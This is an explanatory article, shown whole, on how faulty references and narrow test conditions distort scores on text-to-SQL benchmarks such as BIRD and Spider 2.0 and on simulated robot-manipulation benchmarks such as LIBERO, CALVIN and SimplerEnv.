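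After Yang and colleagues' corrections, all six models they re-tested did worse, and DAIL-SQL's score on Spider fell from 83.7% to 61.8%. Models trained on the old examples had learned to leave out the zeros, so they now failed. When Jin and colleagues corrected part of BIRD, however, most systems' scores rose.

An audit can also miss errors. Jin and colleagues mainly examined examples that the AI reviewer or Arcwise had flagged. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports that in a later project on BIRD's training data, a reviewer based on the same model caught only 24.5% of the errors that human experts flagged. On Mini-Dev, the reviewer found 138 of the 161 errors Arcwise had identified. The training-data experts worked through a long checklist that covered ties, duplicates and missing values, and may have been stricter than Arcwise.

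### Sixteen agents on corrected questions

To measure how much the errors affect rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random examples from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had faults. They changed 41 gold queries, 19 questions, 17 hints and one table description, and added data to the databases for six examples.

One correction needed three of these changes. The question was who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, with no year given and no indication of whether to return a name or an identification number. The gold query sorted the lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes. The researchers reworded the question, rewrote the query to convert the times to numbers, and added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes, so that any query sorting times as text would fail.

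They then ran 16 open-source agents on the original and the corrected examples. Twelve scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. These are some of the largest changes in rank:

| Agent | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. It gained 12 examples in which the researchers had changed only the gold query. In 11 of these, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected gold query, so its earlier rejection was clearly false. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten `DISTINCT` when counting, so their queries counted some items more than once.

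SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, fell from 56% to 52%. Two of the examples it lost were counting questions on which it had made the same mistake as the annotators. Having learned the annotators' habits would explain this, but two examples are little evidence. Most of its losses came from examples in which the question or hint had also changed.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32 (p = 0.23). Unrelated rankings would show a correlation at least this far from zero 23% of the time. The two rankings may still be related, because if the 16 agents are treated as a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

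The sample is also small. A score of 70% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and many of the agents were closer together than that. The original ranking on the sample agreed well with the ranking on the full development set, with a correlation of 0.85, so the sample was not unusual. But the corrected ranking depends on which 48 examples needed correction, and another sample might have favoured other agents.

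The changes to questions and hints also make the result harder to interpret. An agent given a clearer question may write a better query, so its score can rise even if its old query was rightly marked wrong. Of the 26 examples that CHESS gained, 14 had a revised question or hint. When the researchers corrected only the gold queries by hand, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one, so rewording the task changed the order considerably. Adding data to the databases hardly changed it, with a correlation of 0.95.

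CHESS came first under all the correction methods Jin and colleagues tried, so its rise does not depend on the rewording. The AI reviewer's influence on the corrections does not explain the rise either. CHESS and the reviewer both use OpenAI models, but so do OpenSearch-SQL and GSR, which each fell nine places. The experiment is good evidence that faulty references can cause a strong system to be ranked too low, but it is weak evidence about the correct order of all 16 systems.

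### What the maintainers changed

Both benchmarks have changed since the versions that Jin and colleagues audited, so the rates of 52.8% and 62.8% do not apply to the current releases. BIRD's maintainers updated Mini-Dev in July 2025. In November 2025, they released a revision of the whole development set after a team led by five PhD researchers reviewed every question, hint and gold query.

The example that introduces the revised set still shows how hard it is to specify an answer. The system is asked for the characteristics of the school with the highest free-meal rate in a county, "including" four listed items. The gold query returns ten columns, among them the county's name and the number of pupils. A system that returned only the school's name and the four items would fail under ordinary execution accuracy.

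Spider 2.0's maintainers first tried to fix ambiguity by rewording questions. In July 2025 they changed 71 of the 121 questions with public gold queries. Jin and colleagues found that this lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors into six examples. One reworded question asks for the percentage of motorcyclist deaths but defines it as deaths divided by collisions, which could exceed 100% if some collisions kill several people.

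According to Spider 2.0's changelog, the maintainers revised the gold queries on 29 October 2025. They also fixed the scoring software and recalculated the affected leaderboard scores.

### Where the leaderboards stand

By the end of May 2026, the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow was 90.31%, from a system called Native mini. An earlier agent using o1-preview scored 23.58%. Much of this progress is probably real, since models have improved greatly. But the maintainers have published the expected answers to all 547 questions, so developers can adjust their systems to match them, including the wrong ones. A score of 90% is therefore weaker evidence of a system's ability than it would be on hidden questions.

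BIRD's main ranking uses a hidden test set. Thinking Machines put the top score at 82% in August 2026. BIRD also has a separate ranking for single models, which Google Cloud says restricts extra processing around the model. Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% in June, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

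These systems remain well below the 92.96% that people scored with hints. The human score is surprising if the test set has as many wrong gold queries as the development set. Perhaps many of the mistakes do not change the result on the official data, or the people tested shared some of the annotators' habits. Outside researchers cannot check either explanation because the test set is hidden.

Some researchers now use the corrected Mini-Dev instead. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) uses it and warns that the ranking of systems depends substantially on which release one chooses. Zhu and colleagues trained the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 on about 2,500 expert-corrected examples from BIRD's training set. With a majority vote over 16 attempts, it scored 93.0% on the version with only the gold queries corrected.

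Zhu and colleagues call this human-level accuracy, but the model answered public questions with corrected references, while the people answered hidden ones. Their experiments are better evidence that wrong references harm training. A model trained on the corrected examples scored 12% and 14% higher on two parts of Spider 2.0 than the same model trained on BIRD's original data. Different people wrote the Spider 2.0 questions, so the gain is unlikely to come only from learning the correctors' preferences.

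### Asking what the user meant

Some questions have no single right result until the user clarifies them. A good analyst would ask which French Grand Prix the user meant, but ordinary benchmarks don't let a system ask.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) provides a program that simulates the user and answers requests for clarification. Each task begins with an ambiguous request, followed by a follow-up request. In one setting the conversation follows a fixed pattern, and in the other the system decides when to ask the user and when to explore the database. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in the first setting and 17.00% in the second, though much stronger models have appeared since.

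Once the simulated user has clarified what the question means, a test can again require one result. But the simulated user is then part of the test, and its errors can affect the outcome. A competent system can fail because of a misleading reply, or a weak one can pass because a reply reveals too much. BIRD's maintainers plan to add such a setting to their main leaderboard.

LiveSQLBench, from the same team, extends testing to commands that change a database. If the librarian from the earlier example asks a system to delete all loans from before 2020, there may be no table of results to compare. A test can instead check the database afterwards to confirm that the old loans are gone and the others remain. For questions that only retrieve data, LiveSQLBench still relies on a gold query.

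### Queries that call a language model

Several database systems now let a query run a language model on each row. In Google's BigQuery, for example, the operator `AI.IF` can take a film review and the instruction "Determine if the following movie review is positive", and keep the row if the model's output is yes. Two such queries with the same purpose may return different rows, because a slight change in the instruction's wording can change how the model classifies borderline cases.

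*The Stochastic Shift*, published in September 2026, gives an example in which the gold query counted 9 positive reviews of a film. A generated query with a differently worded instruction counted those 9 and 2 more. The generated query fails on execution accuracy, although a reasonable person might accept either count.

The Google researchers generated queries of this kind for two systems and judged them by hand. Execution accuracy accepted only 36% of the correct queries on BigQuery and 25% on the academic system ThalamusDB. These rates imply tiny samples, with 9 of 25 correct queries accepted on BigQuery and 3 of 12 on ThalamusDB. Execution accuracy also accepted 1 of 11 incorrect queries on BigQuery and 2 of 3 on ThalamusDB. Its discriminative power was therefore about 0.27 on BigQuery and −0.42 on ThalamusDB, where incorrect queries passed more often than correct ones. The negative value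 could easily be due to chance, since ThalamusDB had only three incorrect queries, but the low acceptance of correct queries is a serious problem on both systems.

More test databases would not help, since each would contain new borderline cases on which the two instructions could give different results. The researchers instead split each query in two. In the ordinary SQL part, they replace the AI condition with one that is always true, so the results no longer depend on a model's judgement. A language model then compares both parts with those of the gold query, using the results as evidence, and scores the match from 1 to 5. This method judged 35 of 36 queries correctly on BigQuery and 14 of 15 on ThalamusDB. However, the same Gemini model wrote and judged the queries, so it may miss some of its own mistakes, and 51 queries are too few to estimate how often this happens.

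## Robot control in simulation: LIBERO

A benchmark for robot control does not need reference solutions, whereas a text-to-SQL benchmark needs a gold query for every question. This is because a script can check the state of the world after the robot has acted. If the task is to put a bowl in a drawer, the script checks only whether the bowl is in the drawer, so any sequence of movements that gets it there is acceptable.

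Most evaluators do this in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it move. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 everyday tasks for a simulated robot arm and has become the most popular benchmark of its kind. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

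### From instruction to verdict

One of LIBERO's instructions is "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The policy is the program or trained model that chooses the robot's actions. It typically receives the instruction, the position of the arm, and images from two cameras, one facing the table and one on the robot's wrist. It returns a small movement of the arm and gripper. One complete attempt at the task is a rollout. Slightly simplified, a script runs it like this:

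```python
state = simulator.reset(start_state)
for step in range(step_limit):
    action = policy(images(state), arm_position(state), instruction)
    state = simulator.step(action)
    if is_open(top_drawer, state) and is_in(bowl, top_drawer, state):
        return True
return False
```

The condition after `if` is the success predicate. Liu and colleagues define it for this task as two conditions that must both hold. In logical notation:

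Open(top drawer) ∧ In(bowl, top drawer)

According to *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), the tasks that researchers usually report need only five such conditions: On, In, Open, Close and TurnOn. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, so checking them is fast and requires no human judge. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) explains that the script checks them after every step and ends the rollout as a success as soon as they all hold. If s_t is the state after t steps, G the predicate and H the step limit, the policy's true success rate is

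P(G(s_t) = 1 for some t ≤ H)

In a software test, an evaluator can call the leap-year function on any year and check the one answer it returns. A robot policy, by contrast, produces hundreds of actions in a row, and each one changes what the cameras show next. The verdict therefore covers one trajectory from one starting state. If the bowl starts three centimetres further left, every later action may be different. Even two rollouts from the same state can end differently, because some policies choose their actions partly at random.

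### Errors in the verdicts

The success predicate does not check how the robot moved the bowl, what else it knocked over, or whether it understood the instruction. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that monitors forces and positions throughout a rollout, and applies it to a task in which the robot turns on a stove and puts a moka pot on it. Two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, succeeded in 99 of 100 rollouts. In 89 of those successes, the force on the robot exceeded 140 newtons while a finger pressed the stove's button. That limit comes from a standard for robots that work alongside people, and a brief hard press on a button may be harmless. But 27 successes also broke a looser rule, which allowed up to 280 newtons for at most half a second.

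A success can also be momentary. In another task, the robot has to put two mugs on two plates. Mensah and Kress-Gazit repeated OpenVLA-OFT's 47 successful rollouts and let the policy run for one more second after each success. The mugs stayed in place for the whole second in only 16 rollouts. In one of the other 31, the robot was still holding a mug when the mug touched the plate, and then lifted it again. These 31 are not necessarily false acceptances, because the robot might have put the mug back down, but LIBERO ends the rollout too soon to tell.

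The same task produced false rejections. The test requires the centre of each mug to be less than 30 millimetres from the centre of its plate. π0.5 failed 5 of its 50 rollouts, but in all five both mugs were resting on their plates and the limit was missed by no more than 4 millimetres. Counting these rollouts as successes raises π0.5's score from 90% to 100%, equal to that of another policy, VLA-Adapter.

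Developers can write stricter predicates. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) combines the final state with a record of events during the rollout, and does not count a goal that the robot reached but later undid. Monitoring also adds little overhead, since Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool made the control loop only about 18% slower. Deciding which forces, distances and side effects are acceptable is harder, and somebody has to do it for each task.

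### Four suites, tested close to training

LIBERO divides its tasks into four suites:

| Suite | Tasks | What changes between tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | The position of the bowl to pick up; an identical bowl stands elsewhere | Put the bowl next to the ramekin on the plate |
| Object | 10 | The object to pick up | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| Goal | 10 | The goal; the objects and their layout stay the same | Put the bowl on top of the cabinet |
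| LIBERO-100 | 100 | All of these | Put both moka pots on the stove |

Ten of the tasks in the last suite take many steps and form a separate set called Long or LIBERO-10. Researchers usually report results on Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with 50 rollouts for each of the 40 tasks, or 2,000 in total.

For every task, people recorded 50 demonstrations by steering the simulated arm with a three-dimensional mouse, and policies learn by imitating them. Liu and colleagues wanted to study whether a robot can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones, so it made sense to test the robot on tasks it had practised. This arrangement is a much weaker measure of general ability. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test has the same instructions, scenes, objects and goals as the training data, and that only the starting positions differ slightly. In the drawer task,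 for example, the bowl starts at a random point in a square 5 centimetres wide.

Scores are now close to the maximum. OpenVLA, an early vision-language-action model (a policy built on a model trained on images and text), scored 53.7% on Long and between 79% and 89% on the other three suites. *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 rollouts, or 98.7%. With so little room for improvement, many claimed gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

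### A small model without language

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a high score requires general ability by building a policy that plainly lacks it. Their probe has 0.09 billion parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion, and consists of an image encoder and a small network that outputs movements. It had no large-scale training on robot data. It also has no language encoder, so it looks up a learned code for the task by number rather than reading the instruction. This works because each suite has only ten instructions, all known in advance.

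| Suite | Probe, best version | Probe, final version | OpenVLA | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 98.2% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.4% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 94.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 88.0% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The probe's best version scored within one percentage point of the best reported result on three suites. Jiang and colleagues saved several versions during training and chose the one with the highest test score, which makes those results somewhat too high. Other developers can do the same because LIBERO has no separate set of tasks for choosing a version. The version from the end of training, which was not selected this way, still averaged 95.1%.

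The probe remained 6.4 points behind on Long, so doing well on that suite still requires something the probe lacks. The probe also did much worse on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark with more varied objects and scenes, where it scored 60.4%, compared with 95.8% for the best reported policy. Its success on LIBERO is therefore due more to the nature of that benchmark than to any hidden strength of the probe.

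Jiang and colleagues caution that the probe shows a high LIBERO score is not by itself evidence of general ability, but does not show that high-scoring policies lack that ability. They compare this to a written driving test that someone can pass by memorising the answers. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a person can drive well, although many people who pass can.

An early sign of the problem appeared in the original LIBERO experiments. Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions with labels such as "Task 5" and found no significant difference in how well a policy learned the Long tasks.

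### LIBERO-PRO: other positions and other goals

Zhou and colleagues extended LIBERO with new test conditions, much as SWE-ABS adds new tests to a repair benchmark. LIBERO-PRO makes five kinds of change:

- objects have a different colour, texture or size
- objects start in different places
- the instruction has the same meaning but different wording
- the robot has to do a different task in the same scene
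- the surroundings are different

OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5, all still succeeded in at least 90% of rollouts on average when objects looked different or instructions were reworded. When objects changed places, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% on every suite, and π0.5 scored between 8% and 38%. When the tasks changed, no model scored above 1% on any suite.

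Individual rollouts suggest that the policies were repeating memorised movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string such as "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements. The high scores with reworded instructions are therefore poor evidence that a policy understands language, because a policy that ignores the instruction will get them too.

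The benchmark itself caused some of the failures on LIBERO-PRO. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, found that the usual evaluation scripts take the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. The policy then receives the old instruction while the predicate checks the new goal, so a policy that follows its instruction fails. They cite a separate evaluation in which π0.5's score on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once the policy received the right instruction. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) also reports 26% for π0.5. Nobody has established which published scores are affected by this error, but 26% is still far below π0.5's score on the original tasks.

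LIBERO-PRO has other faulty tests, so new test conditions need checking as much as new repair tests do. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes a variant in which the instruction specifies the left moka pot on the stove, but the predicate checks the other pot in nine of ten starting states. In another set of tests, the object that the robot must pick up starts at fixed distances from its original position. Singh and Kanjilal found that moving it 35 centimetres in one direction put it beyond the arm's reach in five of ten tasks. For the other direction, the files place the basket off the table in four tasks.

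The same tests are still informative at shorter distances, where every task is possible. Singh and Kanjilal found that π0.5 succeeded in all 200 rollouts with the object in its usual place. Its success rate was 91% with the object moved 7 centimetres along one axis, 60% at 14 centimetres and 11% at 28 centimetres. This gradual decline suggests that π0.5 adjusts somewhat to the object's position rather than simply replaying one fixed movement.

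### LIBERO-Plus: 10,030 variants

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions: the layout of objects, the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background and the image quality. It began with ten policies that scored between 76.5% and 97.6% on the original tasks.

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose lowered scores the most. UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved, and π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Some other changes lowered scores only slightly. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% on the original tasks to 92.4% with new backgrounds. On the finished benchmark of 10,030 variants, the ten policies' total scores ranged from 15.6% to 69.6%.

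Fei and colleagues also tested how language instructions affect performance. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as with the real one. When they changed both the instruction and the goal, for instance from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success rates dropped almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

### Newer policies on both benchmarks

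Policies from the autumn of 2026 do better on LIBERO-PRO, though not all of them. This table gives average success rates over the four suites:

| Policy | New look | New wording | New positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5, published score | 96% | 96% | 21% | 1% |
| π0.5, later measurement | 87% | 96% | 27% | 26% |
| PatchWAM | 81% | 97% | 9% | 5% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | – | – | 42% | 48% |
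| RageVLA, smaller version | 72% | 93% | 59% | 52% |
| Reasoning model trained on LIBERO | 60% | 73% | 58% | 57% |

*An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports the results for PatchWAM, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports those for the policy of the same name, and *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports those for the reasoning model. The scores for new tasks are hard to compare because teams may have given their policies different instructions.

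LIBERO's original test would rank some of these policies in nearly the reverse order. PatchWAM scored 98.4% on the unchanged tasks but only 9% when objects were moved to new positions. The reasoning model's published averages imply a score of about 74% on the unchanged tasks, but it did far better than PatchWAM when objects were moved.

The best policy that Fei and colleagues first tested on LIBERO-Plus scored 69.6%. Among newer policies trained without the benchmark's varied data, *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% and *PLaW-VLA* (2026) 72.7%. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a version of the policy ABot-M0 that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, about two points more than π0.5. ΔWAM scored 96.2% when the arm's starting pose changed, which had caused most of the earlier policies to fail, but only 58.4% when the layout of objects changed.

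### Weak policies or a weak test?

Jiang and colleagues object that both extended benchmarks test policies under conditions outside their training, so a drop in score may show that a policy generalises poorly rather than that the original test is faulty. For example, a policy trained only on images from one camera position has had no chance to learn about others.

Training experiments support this explanation. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with the camera moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on about 130,000 simulated demonstrations with the objects in random places, so its training covered unusual object positions, which probably explains much of its lead. They also gave the policy an explicit list of object positions, but did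 not measure the effects of the list and the random placement separately.

Whether the drop counts against LIBERO depends on how people use its scores. In each successful rollout, the objects reached the required positions, apart from errors like those with the mugs. A LIBERO-style test measures roughly the right thing for a factory where the camera, the objects and the tasks never change. But its score is not evidence that a robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. A policy that fails when a bottle moves 28 centimetres is inadequate for that job, whether the fault lies in its training or its test.

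Jiang and colleagues also checked whether, over years of use, developers had tuned their policies to LIBERO's particular starting states, which come from a fixed file. They drew new states with the same generator and ran three policies 10,000 times each. Spatial Forcing's success rate fell by 0.62 percentage points, π0.5's fell by 0.14, and SimVLA's rose by 0.30. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance.

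These policies have therefore not memorised individual test cases. But the new starting states came from the same narrow range as the old ones. Drawing more of them makes the score more precise but does not expose the weaknesses that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus found, just as more random inputs between 0 and 1 would not have exposed the faulty GPU kernels. A fairer way to look for such weaknesses is to vary the test only within the range that the training data covers. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, moving the blocks within that range was enough to lower the scores.

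## Test conditions too close to training: CALVIN and SimplerEnv

A household robot has to follow one instruction after another, and each task starts from wherever the last one left things. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) tests this ability on a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch, a button and three coloured blocks. The desk comes in four versions, called scenes A to D, which differ in their textures and in the positions of the door, switch and button. In the most common form of the test, a policy trains on scenes A, B and C and is then tested in the unseen scene D.

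CALVIN defines 34 tasks, and a script checks each one by comparing the state of the desk before and after the attempt. To rotate a block, for example, the robot has to turn it by more than 60 degrees without tipping it by more than 30. A stacked block counts only once the gripper has let go of it. LIBERO's task with the mugs and plates lacks this condition.

The test consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions. A policy receives the next instruction only after it has completed the current one, and its score is the average number it completes per chain. If every instruction succeeded independently with the same probability q, the policy would complete at least k instructions with probability q^k, so the average would be

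q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵

A success rate of 94% per instruction then gives an average of 4.17 out of 5 instructions completed, and 85% gives 3.15. In 2021, Mees and colleagues' baseline completed all five instructions in fewer than one chain in 1,000, even in the scene it had trained on. By mid-2026, the best reported average in the unseen scene was 4.78.

CALVIN's test instructions are worded differently from its training instructions, to check that a policy understands language. The small probe that Jiang and colleagues used on LIBERO gets a task number instead of an instruction, yet it averaged 3.24 in the unseen scene, more than the 2.48 reported for RoboFlamingo, a policy with 3 billion parameters. The probe still scored far below the best policies, so the shortcut works less well on CALVIN than on LIBERO.

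### Moving the blocks within the training range

In CALVIN's training data, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but in the released test they always start in the same places. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions and angles from the training range and changed nothing else. They tested X-VLA, a vision-language-action model with 0.9 billion parameters, and two older policies. The last column of the table gives the success rate per instruction, calculated with the formula above.

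| Policy | Average, released positions | Average, redrawn positions | Chains with all five completed | Implied success per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9% → 45.9% | 94% → 85% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1% → 29.6% | 86% → 78% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9% → 14.5% | 76% → 69% |

The policies had trained with blocks all over the range that the new positions came from, so poor generalisation outside that range can't explain the drop. A policy that was equally good across the range would have scored about the same as before. These three do better at the released positions than across the range as a whole, so the official score overstates what they learned. A policy can come to fit a test in this way without training on it, because developers tend to keep the designs and versions that score best.

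Drawing new chains of instructions from the official generator changed the averages by at most 0.11, so the policies had not memorised particular test cases, just as they had not on LIBERO.

Jiang and colleagues note that later policies lost more. Much of that pattern comes from the scoring, since a small change in the success rate per instruction has a larger effect on the average when the rate is high. Per instruction, all three policies lost between 7 and 9 points. Similar losses would also occur if the released positions were easier to reach, and the experiment does not rule this out. An evaluator could check by having a person steer the arm from both sets of positions. Whatever the cause, the released test overstates how well the policies perform under the conditions they trained for.

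### SimplerEnv and real robots

CALVIN trains and tests policies in the same simulator. SimplerEnv, also called SIMPLER, tests policies trained on real robots. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) recreated two real set-ups in simulation, one with a Google robot and one with a small arm called WidowX, so that developers could compare policies without running a robot.

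SimplerEnv matches the robot's movements by replaying recorded actions in the simulator and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm follows the real arm's path. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a drink can that the real robot had picked up with the same actions. To match what the camera sees, SimplerEnv places a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated arm and objects, and copies real colours and textures onto them. Its friction values are typical ones for each material, not measurements.

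On the Google robot's tasks, the simulated and real success rates of six policies had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924, where 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The correlation was only 0.308 when simulated success rates were replaced with the policies' errors in predicting recorded actions, a common substitute for running them. However, three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, one of them at the very beginning, and policies are easier to rank when some have barely started to learn.

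Li and colleagues also introduced a measure that gives more weight to serious ranking mistakes. For each policy, an evaluator finds all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in real success rate. With R_i as the real success rate of policy i, the average over N policies is

(1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j|, counting only policies j that the simulator misranks against i

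Swapping two policies in the ranking counts as 0.3 for each if they succeed 80% and 50% of the time, but as 0.01 if their success rates differ by one percentage point. SimplerEnv's average was 0.056.

The simulator also predicted that the policy Octo-Base would be sensitive to the robot arm's colouring, which nobody had tested on a real robot. Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3% of simulated rollouts with one realistic colouring of the arm and in none with the simulator's original colouring. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

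Later studies found a weaker match. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer policies on a different real robot and on matching tasks in three simulators. SimplerEnv's average correlation with the real results was 0.40, compared with 0.79 for REALM, the best of the three. These figures are rough because the study had only five policies and ran five real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

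*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared SimplerEnv's scores for five policies with published real-robot results. Kendall's τ was 0.60, which means that 8 of the 10 pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The measure of serious ranking mistakes was 0.064, almost as low as in the original study, so the misranked policies were mostly close in performance. SimplerEnv may therefore still help separate good policies from poor ones, but it is doubtful that it can reliably identify the best of several good ones.

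SimplerEnv's pasted background works only with a fixed camera, but many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solved this by reconstructing whole scenes in 3D from short videos. Its simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with real ones, but only after each policy was briefly trained on simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, *SimFoundry* (2026) obtained a correlation of 0.911 with its own reconstructed scenes and one more than 0.59 lower for PolaRiS. How well simulated scores predict real performance thus depends on both the simulator and how evaluators prepare the policies.

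Jain and colleagues also ran their policies on LIBERO. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

### Three changes to a stacking task

SimplerEnv's WidowX test has four tasks: stacking a green block on a yellow one, and putting a carrot on a plate, a spoon on a towel and an eggplant in a basket. Each has 24 fixed starting arrangements. Jiang and colleagues changed the stacking task in three ways, each tested separately. They asked for the yellow block on the green one, started the blocks on support blocks instead of on the table, or randomized the blocks' positions and the arm's starting pose. The table gives success rates over 288 rollouts per policy and condition.

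| Policy | Official task | Blocks on supports | Colours reversed | Random positions and arm pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 31.3% | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| Dexbotic | 44.8% | 27.4% | 47.6% | 38.9% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 20.8% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| CogACT-Base | 20.8% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 10.8% |

The two weaker policies did clearly worse with reversed colours and with random positions, while the two stronger ones did clearly worse only when the blocks started on supports. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance. With a single fixed camera, it is hard to tell a raised block from one further away, so Jiang and colleagues suggest that the stronger policies may act as if every block lies on the table.

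They argue that all three changes stay within the training data, BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations on a real WidowX arm. The evidence for the colours is good. Of 53,192 demonstrations, 41 put green on yellow and 30 put yellow on green, so training on these data alone should give a policy little preference for the official order. The evidence for the support blocks is weaker. The word "tower" appears in 282 demonstrations, but this does not show how often the robot picked up an already raised block and stacked it on another. Part of the stronger policies' drop in performance may therefore be due to poor generalisation.

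### Training beside the test

SimplerEnv does not restrict the training data, so a developer can also train in the simulator itself. A high score on the WidowX test therefore may not show that a policy can transfer what it learned on a real robot to a simulated one. X-VLA, which was trained on a broad mixture of real and simulated data, has a reported score of 92 successes in 96 rollouts, or 95.8%. Jiang and colleagues tried to match this with four policies of only 22 million parameters, one for each task.

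For each task, a script recorded 120 successful demonstrations in the simulator, five for each of the 24 official starting arrangements. It shifted the objects by about 2.5 millimetres and turned them by up to 15 degrees, so the training conditions were almost identical to the test conditions. Together, the policies succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts, or 94.8%. The probe, a larger network of similar design, was trained on the real demonstrations in BridgeData V2 and scored 0%.

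Jiang and colleagues adjusted the script that generated the demonstrations until the scores were high. The 94.8% therefore shows that a small policy can score this high, but it is not an estimate of how reliable these policies are. Nobody can tell from a score of about 95% whether a policy transferred skills from real demonstrations or was trained in conditions close to the test's. The small policies resemble a program that stores the expected answers to a fixed list of tests, although they can handle slight shifts.

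The scores of 94.8% and 95.8% were also measured under different rules. According to *H-VLA* (2026), X-VLA's evaluation allowed 1,200 steps per rollout instead of 60, ended a rollout as soon as it succeeded and changed the camera settings for the eggplant task. These changes probably explain much of the gap between X-VLA's reported average and the 59.7% that Jiang and colleagues measured for stacking within 60 steps.

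Keeping the starting arrangements secret, as RepoMod-Bench does with its tests, would stop developers from recording demonstrations around each one, but they could still train in the simulator on the whole range of possible arrangements. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require developers to report how close it is to the test.

### RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0

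Two newer benchmarks vary their objects and scenes more widely. RoboCasa uses a program to generate kitchens and the objects in them. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. Its varied setting changes the background, lighting and table height and adds objects that the robot should ignore. The probe scored 18.8% on RoboCasa, compared with 79.2% for the best reported policy. In RoboTwin 2.0's varied setting, it scored 59.4%, compared with 96.1% for the best reported policy.

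Jiang and colleagues attribute the probe's poor results to this wider variation, but their figures suggest that it is not the only cause. RoboTwin 2.0 also has a plain setting, with a fixed background and no extra objects, and the probe scored only one point higher there. It had trained on 500 varied demonstrations per task and apparently learned to cope with this variation. Its scores differed far more between tasks than between settings, ranging in the plain setting from 100% for shaking a bottle to 8% for hanging up a mug. The tasks therefore probably account for much of the probe's deficit. Its low scores still show that this shortcut fails on both benchmarks, though another might work.

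### New conditions as new test inputs

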